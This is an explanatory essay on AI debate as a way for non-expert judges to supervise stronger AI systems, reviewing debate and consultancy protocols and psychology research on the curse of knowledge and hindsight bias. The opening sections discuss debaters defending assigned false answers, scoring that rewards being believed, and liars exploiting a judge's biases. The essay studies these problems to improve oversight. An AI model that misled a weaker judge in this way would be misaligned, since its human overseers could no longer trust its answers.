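# The curse of knowledge and the limits of non-expert human judges in AI debate

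## Why AI debate depends on people who do not know the answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one. Debate therefore depends on an exchange between those who know something and someone who does not. Psychologists have long studied such exchanges among people, including how non-experts decide which expert to believe and the curse of knowledge, which is the tendency to overestimate how far others know, or could work out, what we know ourselves.

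Developers need such a method because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then train the first model to earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. When they cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, in which a model writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

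Hiring more raters helps with random errors, which roughly cancel out over enough data, but not with systematic ones. If most raters find the same wrong answer attractive, training rewards the model for repeating it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly evaluate a stronger AI system despite such errors.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) derives debate from the limits of what a person can supervise unaided. When a person can do a task, such as labelling a photograph, a model can learn by imitating them. A person who cannot steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one, so a model can learn from their judgments. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could be trained to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may also be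 flawed and need criticism in turn. In a debate, the two sides continue this exchange until the person can decide.

### One question under four procedures

Suppose a judge must decide whether the captain or the engineer sabotaged the ship in a science fiction story. Anyone who reads the story closely can tell that the engineer did. Michael and colleagues used real stories of this kind, averaging about 28,000 characters, because judges can hardly guess what happens in a fictional story they haven't read.

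In the direct-answer baseline, the simplest procedure, the judge reads the question and two options and picks one without any AI system arguing for either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this baseline both with and without giving the judge the story the question is about. A judge without the story is close to guessing, so any protocol worth using should do better. Matching a judge who has read the whole story would be a much stronger result.

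In a debate, both debaters read the story and the judge does not. The experimenters assign one debater to argue that the answer is the captain and the other to argue that it is the engineer. Under Michael and colleagues' rules, the debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters take turns. A debater can write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software marks these quotations as verbatim, and they are the only part of the debate that a debater cannot make up. The first debater might quote a line that puts the captain in the engine room, and the second might respond with the next line, in which the captain finds the damage already done. On each turn, the judge gives a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue the debate.

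When the judge stops, everyone receives a score. The judge's is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's own answer. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. If the judge continues twice and ends 80% sure that the engineer did it, the judge scores about −0.42, the debater arguing for the engineer −0.32 and the debater arguing for the captain −2.32. The judge does best by being right and by reporting honest confidence. The debaters' formula contains no term for truth at all; a debater gains only by being believed.

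In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues make debate a zero-sum game in which each system is trained on the judge's verdicts to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate or a judge. Kenton and colleagues instead use a language model as the judge. It reads the transcript of a debate, which has three rounds by default, and gives its verdict without asking any questions.

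Consultancy removes one of the debaters. The remaining one, the consultant, has read the story and must defend an answer that the experimenters choose at random. The judge questions the consultant and then chooses an answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive source and nobody to contradict it. Because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge learns nothing just from seeing it defend the captain. Random assignment also makes consultancy a rather easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, since a deployed model would presumably be right more than half the time.

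In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own side. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), which proposed the idea, would train the consultant to choose and defend whichever answer it can make most convincing, and would then take its choice as the final answer. Kenton and colleagues left the decision with the judge and did no training. They took their ordinary consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They built an "open debate" in a similar way, with one debater defending the model's own answer and the other opposing it. In the story of the ship, a consultant that reports its own reading will defend the engineer, while one that has learned only to convince will defend the captain if that makes a more convincing story.

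Roger's case for open consultancy depends on the best argument for the correct answer being more convincing than the best argument for the incorrect one. If it is, a consultant that knows how convincing both arguments are and wants to convince the judge will choose the correct answer, even if it has bad intentions. One commenter on Roger's post doubted that this condition holds for a judge who hears only one side. The commenter could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A lay judge might accept either on its own, but only one would hold up if the judge saw them side by side. On this view, debate helps because the judge can compare opposing arguments, and open consultancy, which Roger describes as almost ordinary RLHF, lacks that comparison.

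### The premise that a lie is harder to defend

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali, and the judge, who likes warm places, leans towards Bali. The first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska then looks right until the second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure of Bali before thinking of the passport, then wrongly sure of Alaska before learning of the expedited service. The debate therefore ends when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, however confident the judge already feels.

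They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*. Working alone, *H* can settle only questions that are easy to compute, the class P. If an agent may hand *H* a proposed solution *x* to check, *H* can settle questions in the larger class NP. With an opponent who may give any reply *y*, the question becomes

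∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or in words: is there an opening argument about question *q* that survives every possible reply? Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains problems that seem far beyond the reach of *H* alone.

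Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Alice states how many primes there are up to 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after twenty divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

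This judge, however, never misreads a number or favours Bob because it likes him. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether the claim holds for people is an empirical question, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for experiments to answer it. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so the paper proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. The experiments would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Much of the difficulty is in establishing which strategy wins, because honest debaters might beat novice liars but lose to practised ones. Subject experts may be poor liars, since they have mostly trained to tell the truth.

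The task must also be one where the experimenters know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, and the judge can check something. For example, two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result if the judge did not see it and never will. The debater who is lying should not reveal it by hesitating, since an AI system might not hesitate. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct a judge's biases if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and that debaters would otherwise win by exploiting those biases. They described the threshold as an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on.

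### Two gaps and two difficulties

A judge can know less than a debater by lacking either information or expertise. In the story of the ship, the judge lacks the text, and showing the missing pages would close the gap. Michael and colleagues call this an "expertise gap", but they also note that debaters with unlimited time could remove it by revealing the entire story, which makes it an information gap. AISI's code example shows an expertise gap. The rater can see every line but still cannot tell what the program will do, and seeing the code again would not help.

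Experimenters like information gaps because they can turn any competent reader into a non-expert by hiding a document. Kenton and colleagues object that advanced AI systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and other skills, as well as in what they have read. They therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. The type of gap also affects how useful a quotation is, because a verified line from a story gives the judge a fact to reason from, while a verified line from a proof may not help a judge who cannot follow proofs.

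There are also two difficulties on the human side. The first is the curse of knowledge, which affects experts. An expert may leave out a step because it seems obvious, or fail to notice that the listener has understood a word in a different sense. The second affects the judge, who may be unable to tell whether an explanation is true even when the expert gives it in full and at the right level. An expert without the curse of knowledge would be easier to follow, but would probably be more dangerous if lying, because a liar who understands what the judge knows can also predict what the judge will miss.

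Irving and Askell describe an informal debate that shows both the curse of knowledge and the limits of a non-expert judge. Two experts argued before a layperson about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which is roughly the question of whether flipping coins lets an algorithm efficiently solve any problem it otherwise couldn't. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never realised what the judge was thinking, so an easily corrected mistake went uncorrected. The curse of knowledge may not fully explain this, because the rules allowed the judge very little interaction and the debater had little chance to find out. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. Such questions can show a debater where the judge is lost, but they help less when the judge follows every sentence and cannot check any of them.

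### Why the question has become pressing

AI systems can now argue at length on technical subjects, which they could not do in 2019, and the human judge has become the part of debate that researchers understand least. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can review only so much work, and they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The fifth bottleneck, "expertise-limited verification", describes the debate judge's difficulty most directly, because AI systems increasingly work beyond what people can check without help. Voudouris and colleagues add that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the cognitive and social side of the judgements on which training depends.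 Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, is a co-author of the paper, so this criticism comes partly from inside the debate programme.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are concerned about AI systems that carry out safety research, whose results people must then assess. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of some of it is systematically flawed. Training on human approval then leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Debate and similar protocols break a hard question into smaller ones, but they assume that one person can judge each smaller question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect even experts to disagree about some of these questions, though they still think the division is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.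 To find out where that is, they suggest using tasks that specialists find easy to check and non-specialists find hard. Researchers can then treat the specialist's verdict as the truth and measure how much closer to it a protocol brings the non-specialist.

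## How knowing an answer distorts estimates of what others know

An honest debater has to guess what the judge already knows or could work out in order to decide how much to explain. Psychologists and economists have measured guesses of this kind since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they give some people an answer, withhold it from others, and ask those who have it to predict what the others will think. The predictions tend to be too close to the answer.

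### Judging an event after learning its outcome

The research began with hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students at Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence stating that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had.

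Students who didn't read the extra sentence gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across four events. In every one, students gave the reported outcome a higher chance when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

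Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and might sensibly conclude that they always had a better chance than the passage suggested. Fischhoff acknowledged this, and ran two further experiments in which students should have ignored the outcome completely. In one, students who knew the outcome had to answer as they would have if they had not known it, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither gain was reliably smaller than the original 10.8.

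Students also rated the importance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The remark about officers learning caution scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. The pattern was similar among students who were trying to ignore the outcome. Knowing how the war ended had changed which facts looked important, and the students expected readers who didn't know the ending to find the same facts important. An expert who thinks a clue is obvious may likewise be influenced by already knowing the answer.

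People misremember their own past opinions too. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

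### Paying people to ignore what they know

Economists had reasons to doubt that such errors would matter outside a psychology laboratory. Participants with no money at stake may answer carelessly, people in real jobs learn from their mistakes, and in a market people who avoid the errors can profit from those who make them. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested all three possibilities. It also introduced the term "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested.

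The experiment began with 51 students at the Wharton business school, who read reports from Value Line, a firm that advises investors, on eight real but little-known companies. Each report gave the company's earnings per share through the 1970s and an analyst's view of its prospects for 1980. The students predicted the 1980 earnings and received a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students had to estimate what the uninformed students had predicted.

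Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, is an example of how the extra figure could mislead them. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. A reader who knows the 1980 figure can see that those 30 cents account for the whole rise, and may suppose that any careful reader would have added them back, even though the acquisition is just one remark among many to someone who doesn't know that figure.

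To measure the error, Camerer and colleagues wrote a simple model. Let *X* be the 1980 earnings, *I*₀ the information the uninformed students had, and *I*₁ the same information plus the actual result. E(*X* | *I*₀) is then the uninformed forecast and E(*X* | *I*₁) the informed one, which here is just the true figure. Someone who could set the result aside would estimate the uninformed forecast correctly, as E(*X* | *I*₀). The model supposes that people instead produce a weighted average of that forecast and their own:

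E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = *w* E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) E(*X* | *I*₀).

The left-hand side is the informed person's estimate of the uninformed forecast. The weight *w* measures the curse of knowledge and ranges from 0, where there is none, to 1, where the informed person assumes that everybody knows the result.

Suppose the uninformed students predicted $3.46 for Diamond Shamrock on average. An informed student with *w* = 0.6 would estimate their prediction at 0.6 × $3.66 + 0.4 × $3.46 = $3.58. With *w* = 0.3, the estimate would be $3.52. Researchers can also work out *w* from an estimate. An estimate of $3.58 is 12 cents too high, and the gap between $3.46 and $3.66 is 20 cents, so *w* = 12/20 = 0.6.

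The informed Wharton students also traded in two markets of nine people each. They bought and sold certificates that paid a dividend equal to the uninformed students' average prediction, so in the example a Diamond Shamrock certificate would pay $3.46. A trader who believed it was worth $3.58 would pay too much, and a less biased trader could profit by selling at that price, even without owning any certificates first. Each company's certificates traded for two four-minute periods. Prices settled between the uninformed prediction and the actual earnings, and moved slightly towards the uninformed prediction as traders gained experience.

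For comparison, 32 business students at the University of Chicago made the same estimates without a market, earning a dollar for each estimate accurate to within 10%. Thirteen of them learned the correct answer after every guess, but this feedback did not reduce their bias. Estimates by people who had traded were about half as biased as the students'. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012), which reviews this evidence, puts the bias at about 60% for individual judgments and 30% for market prices, the two values of *w* in the example above.

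Predicting other people's forecasts was not difficult in itself, since when Camerer and colleagues asked other Chicago students to guess the uninformed prediction without showing them the actual earnings, the guesses scattered evenly around the right answer. The market seems to have reduced the bias without removing it from every trader. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and sales, and so had more influence on the price. An expert explaining something alone has no market to correct the bias. An opposing debater may not correct it either, because in the experiments on stories both debaters have read the text and may overestimate what the judge can infer.

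The finding has two weaknesses. The markets reduced bias by a statistically reliable amount for only three of the eight companies. Individual estimates also earned the dollar if they were within 10%, so a student in the example who answered $3.66 would still have been paid. Trading profits had no such tolerance, however, and traders still made the error.

People do not seem to anticipate this distortion. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, gave 14 people up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle and asked others to predict how long one of them would take. The 14 spent 422 seconds on average, and eight never finished. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who knew it guessed 216. The informed predictors also earned less, $1.46 against $1.77, but the difference was only marginally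 significant. Another 53 participants could tie their pay to either kind of predictor, and 33 chose one who knew the solution.

In a second experiment, participants watched two almost identical pictures alternate on a screen and estimated how many of their classmates would spot the difference. About 20% did. Almost a third of participants were willing to pay to learn the difference before making their estimate, and Madarász reports that buying it raised estimates from about 30% to 55%. In a third experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues found that experience and feedback reduced the error, unlike the feedback in the earnings study. It may be easier to learn how often people fail at one kind of puzzle than how eight different company reports read to someone else. The preference for informed predictors matters when choosing questions for a non-expert judge, because people would naturally ask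 an expert how hard a question is.

### Tapping out a song

The most famous demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's unpublished 1990 Stanford doctoral dissertation. Newton asked some participants to choose a well-known song from a list and tap its rhythm for a listener, who had to name it. Listeners named only 3 of 120 songs (2.5%). According to Madarász, the tappers had predicted about 50%. Tappers can hear the melody in the taps because they know the song, but listeners hear only knocks.

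Overconfidence in their own tapping probably does not fully explain the tappers' overestimates. In follow-up studies that Madarász summarises, bystanders who knew the song but did no tapping also greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise it, while bystanders who did not know the song made no such error. Researchers later found similar overestimates when people spoke to each other or wrote emails. These studies support the direction of Newton's result, but the twenty-fold gap comes from a single unpublished study of an unusually poor means of communication. A rhythm leaves out most of what identifies a song, and the listener could not ask for a hint. People who explain things in words and take questions should do much better.

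According to the same review, people overestimate how often others can read their emotions and detect their lies. Dishonest human debaters who expect the judge to catch them lying may therefore avoid lies that would have worked.

### Why people cannot set the answer aside

Psychologists have mainly proposed two causes. One is a failure of inhibition, in which people cannot fully suppress the answer while thinking about someone who lacks it. On this account, a tapper cannot stop hearing the melody. The other is fluency misattribution, in which the answer comes to mind quickly and people take this ease as a sign that it is obvious. On this account, the song's name comes easily to the tapper, who concludes that the song is easy to recognise.

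Both accounts differ from simple egocentrism, the assumption that others see things as we do. An egocentric person should project ignorance onto others as readily as knowledge. Birch and Bloom (2003), in *Children Are Cursed*, tested this by asking three- to five-year-olds whether a puppet knew what was inside some toys. Children who had seen inside the toys overestimated what the puppet knew, but those who hadn't did not overestimate its ignorance. The error therefore seems to come from having knowledge, at least in children.

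Age differences in the bias give some support to the inhibition explanation. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes a study of people aged 3 to 95 that found more bias in preschool children and older adults than in the ages between. The ability to suppress a response is also weaker at both ends of life. But inhibition does not fully explain the bias. Among children aged three to five, those who showed more hindsight bias were also worse at predicting the actions of someone with a false belief, even after researchers controlled for age, language and inhibitory control. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that inhibition is only part of the explanation.

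Ghrear and colleagues report that the bias survives both explicit warnings and cash rewards, but this does not show that fluency causes the bias that remains. Fluency would explain the result, because a person to whom an answer feels obvious has no reason to think there is anything to suppress. However, people who try to suppress the answer and fail would produce the same result.

Fischhoff favoured a different explanation, that people absorb an outcome into their understanding of the event and then read the evidence differently, as the students did when they rated the British officers' caution. Trying to forget the outcome would then not be enough, because the new reading of the evidence would remain. Work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), which *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up, is strong evidence for an account of this sort. Participants estimated some quantity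 for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. Their memories shifted towards the true values even when they had only learned the values of *other* objects of the same kind. In that case they had no answer to suppress and none that could come to mind too easily. They had become better at estimating and could not recover how they had thought before.

None of these findings rules out the other causes. Ghrear and colleagues expect several causes to operate together, with the contribution of each changing with age. The third explanation may be the most troubling for experts, because years of training change how a person reads a problem far more than one extra fact does.

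### Judging someone else's performance with the answer in hand

People who know an answer also assess those who had to work without it. Teachers, accident investigators and medical reviewers all do this. Madarász, an economist, modelled what happens when they overestimate how much of their information the other person had, and called the error information projection. Suppose you know something, and another person has a probability *p* of knowing it too. If you project information, you behave as if that probability were

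(1 − ρ)*p* + ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (you assume that everyone knows what you know). If a colleague has a 20% chance of having read a report that you have read, and your ρ is 0.5, you will treat the chance as 60%.

This model differs from the weighted average in the earnings study, where a biased person expects other people's estimates to resemble their own. In this model, a biased person imagines that others have the biased person's information in addition to their own, and so overestimates how well they could perform. The two models' predictions differ whenever the other person knows something that the biased person does not.

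Madarász applies the model to a radiologist who examines an ambiguous X-ray. Later scans reveal where the tumour was, and an evaluator who looks back at the original X-ray can now see it easily. Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the radiologist's reputation. Half of radiologists are good and half are poor. From the original X-ray alone, good ones find the tumour 60% of the time and poor ones 20%. The evaluator, who cannot help seeing the tumour, believes the figures should be 90% and 30%.

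If the radiologist finds the tumour, the evaluator becomes 75% confident that the radiologist is good. This is correct, because good radiologists succeed three times as often as poor ones under either set of figures. If the radiologist misses the tumour, the evaluator's confidence falls to 12.5%, when it should be 33%. Radiologists find the tumour 40% of the time, so the evaluator's average confidence is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 37.5%. An unbiased evaluator would average 50%, which is the actual share of good radiologists.

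Under the model's assumptions, this underestimation occurs whatever the evaluator believed at the start, and it grows as the evaluator gains more useful information. A more thorough investigation therefore produces a harsher verdict on average. People who solve hard problems can also get too little credit. A mathematical proof may be easy to follow once someone has found it, and observers underrate its author if they assume the author had that understanding from the start.

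Professionals who expect to be judged this way have reason to protect themselves. In the model, a radiologist orders an unnecessary second scan because the evaluator will probably see one later, and having it in advance narrows the gap between what the two know. A social worker avoids a phone call that might produce an ambiguous warning, because the warning will look clear if a child is later hurt. Madarász cites surveys in which doctors admit to ordering both too many tests and too few. This fits the model, but fear of lawsuits could produce much of the same behaviour, especially since hindsight also affects negligence verdicts.

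Researchers who study debate usually know the correct answers. When they read a transcript in which the judge believed the wrong debater, the decisive quotation may seem obvious to them, and the judge may seem careless for having missed it. This problem does not affect counts of how often judges are right, but it can affect explanations of why a particular judge went wrong and decisions about whether an honest debater's argument "should" have been convincing.

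### Which effects hold up

Replications of the 1975 hindsight experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an effect of *d* = 0.60, meaning the groups' averages differed by 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, may describe the same data, because its abstract is very similar to theirs.

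These failures are less worrying because the evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond a few passages about obscure wars. Chen and colleagues also reproduced a different hindsight experiment from 1977, with 608 participants and *d* = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Madarász counts hundreds of studies, including one of 75 practising physicians. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias in settings from clinical diagnosis to patent evaluation, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Hindsight bias is real, but its size depends on the material and perhaps on the population. There is also good evidence that people overestimate what others know or can solve. This appears in experiments with company reports, puzzles, pictures and songs, although many of them were small.

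The evidence is much weaker for Birch and Bloom's well-known claim that knowledge distorts adults' reasoning about other people's beliefs when it points to somewhere the other person might plausibly look. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), they told participants about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. The best answer is blue, because Vicki can't know that the violin has moved. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it had moved. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container in a different spot made no significant difference.

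Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of this experiment with 3,074 people in total. Across all seven, knowing where the violin was had an effect of *d* = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment, and plausibility had an effect of 0.24, compared with 0.65. In the largest version, with about 300 people in each condition, participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 22%, while those who did not know where the violin was gave it 17%.

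The original study had about 50 people in each condition. If the true effects are as small as these, it had a 17% chance of detecting the effect of knowledge and a 22% chance of detecting the effect of plausibility. Both chances were below the 33% threshold Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt had set, so they counted their results as a failure to replicate, even though the effects went in the same direction as in the original study. A study would need 394 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

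Even the small effect may not come from knowledge. In one of the seven experiments, participants also gave the red container higher ratings when they knew that the violin was in the purple one, and when the story never mentioned anybody moving the violin. Samuel (2023) points out in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* that other researchers have reported the original effect in similar tasks. But in Samuel's last two experiments, participants who did not know where a ball had gone gave more probability to boxes the story had never mentioned than participants who knew. Samuel suspects that people are more prone to egocentric errors when they have to deliberate about something uncertain.

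Young children have much more trouble with such tasks. Ghrear and colleagues gave 230 children aged three to six a similar story with four containers. When the three-year-olds did not know where the object had gone, they did significantly better and were as accurate as the five- and six-year-olds.

The adult results may differ because the participants had to work out different things. The violin story includes the one fact that matters, that Vicki was out of the room, and most adults use it well. Tappers have to imagine how a rhythm sounds without the melody, and investors have to imagine how a report reads without the final figure. A debater facing an information gap is closer to the participants in the violin story, because the debater knows that the judge has not read the text and can keep that in mind. Across an expertise gap, the debater has to imagine how an argument sounds to someone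 who cannot follow all of it, and people are much worse at that.

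## How experts explain to novices, and whether language models do better

Like a teacher, a doctor or someone on a computer helpdesk, a debater facing an expertise gap has to explain things to people who cannot yet fully follow them. Research on teachers and advisers mostly finds that explaining things for a living does not cure them of the curse of knowledge, and that expertise brings some extra problems.

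### What experts leave out

A beginner solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 has to decide to subtract the 5 before dividing by 3, and can describe that decision afterwards. A mathematician just writes *x* = 5. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) attribute this difference to memory in *Expert Blind Spot*. Novices work deliberately, one step at a time, and remember each step well enough to describe it. With practice the steps become automatic and leave little memory, so experts who think aloud while working have less to report. An expert who omits a step from an explanation may not remember taking it.

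This makes the error harder to correct than the one in the earnings experiment. The informed students in that experiment knew exactly which figure to ignore, but experts cannot allow for a step they no longer notice.

*The Curse of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker considers the curse the main cause of opaque writing. Writers do not realize that readers may not know their jargon, may need steps that seem too obvious to mention, or may be unable to picture the scene the writer has in mind. Pinker sees this even in articles that academics write for each other.

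That is one author's observation, but an experiment supports part of it. In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners instructed novices in wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. For example, a beginner might say which wire goes into which hole, while an expert might say to complete the circuit.

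Experts also overestimate how well they can explain. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of topics. When they gave full explanations, they were surprised by how little they understood. More educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overrated themselves on topics related to their college major. Based on their third experiment, Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not recognising how much detail they had forgotten since they studied the subject. Forgetting should matter less for an AI debater with the source text in front of it. Losing awareness of automatic steps could still matter if the debater reaches an answer by a route it cannot report.

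### Guessing what beginners will find hard

In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to learn basic tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, experts badly underestimated the time beginners needed. Hinds tried to correct the predictions in several ways, including making people aware of problems that could come up during the task, but the experts still underestimated.

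Teachers get evidence about beginners every day, yet many still misjudge what beginners find hard. Nathan and colleagues describe a study in which 105 teachers ranked six kinds of mathematics problem from easiest to hardest for their students. The problems came as stories, sentences about numbers or equations, and the unknown was either the result (arithmetic) or a starting quantity (algebra). For example, a story problem might say that four tickets and a $6 programme cost $50 and ask for the price of a ticket. The equation version is 4*x* + 6 = 50.

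Students who had completed a year of algebra solved more than half of the verbal problems but less than 30% of the equations. The 39 high school teachers had expected the equations to be easier, reasoning that an equation is "pure math", while a student has to understand a verbal problem and translate it into an equation before solving it. The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, thought students would find their own ways to solve the verbal problems. Their ranking of the problem types had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' actual results, equivalent to putting 13 of the 15 pairs of types in the right order, while the high school teachers' ranking had a correlation of zero.

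Middle and high school teachers also teach different students, so their mathematical training may not explain the difference. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) avoided this problem by studying 48 people who were still preparing to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, regardless of their training programme or what they planned to teach. This is still a correlation in a small group, and people who choose advanced mathematics may always have found equations easy.

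Nathan and colleagues think the same blind spot contributed to the failure of the "New Math", an American curriculum that grew out of reforms in the 1950s. Mathematicians based it on set theory and number theory, which organise the subject at university, and assumed that children who saw this structure would understand the rest.

Learning how to teach may counteract the problem. In a study by Grossman that the same paper describes, six English teachers all knew literature well, but only three had trained as teachers. Those three took 78% of the readings for an imaginary class of 14-year-olds from books for teenagers. The other three took 72% from the literary canon, apparently expecting students to be as interested in it as they had been. Six people are too few to establish much, but the comparison suggests that experts who also know something about beginners can avoid misjudging them.

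### Telling experts what the listener knows

Experts may rely on their own knowledge to predict what novices know because they have nothing better to go on. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* gives this explanation after four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and repeatedly estimated how many novices would know the answers. If this is right, a warning about the curse gives experts nothing to base their estimates on, so telling them a fact about the listener should help more.

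Experts do not reliably pick up such facts from conversation. Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, in *Diagnosis and repair*, describe two failures common to tutors and online medical advisers. These experts generally do not notice where a layperson's understanding is wrong, and when they do, they often state the correct information without explaining the mistake. Suppose a patient believes that antibiotics kill viruses. An adviser who replies "you have a virus, so you don't need antibiotics" is correct, but the patient may still not see why having a virus makes antibiotics unnecessary. The honest debater in the argument about P and BPP failed in the first way, by never realising what the judge had misunderstood.

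Jörg Wittwer, Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl, then at the University of Freiburg, studied what happens when someone tells an expert directly what a layperson knows. Their 2004 paper, *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, examined this at computer helpdesks, where the expert writes an answer and the customer reads it later. The expert cannot see whether the customer looks puzzled or stop to check that the customer is following.

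In work the group published in 2005, experts had accurate information about the layperson's knowledge, false information, or none. Laypeople learned more from the experts with accurate information than from either of the other groups. If experts had improved merely because a description of the layperson reminded them to think about their reader, a false description should have worked as well.

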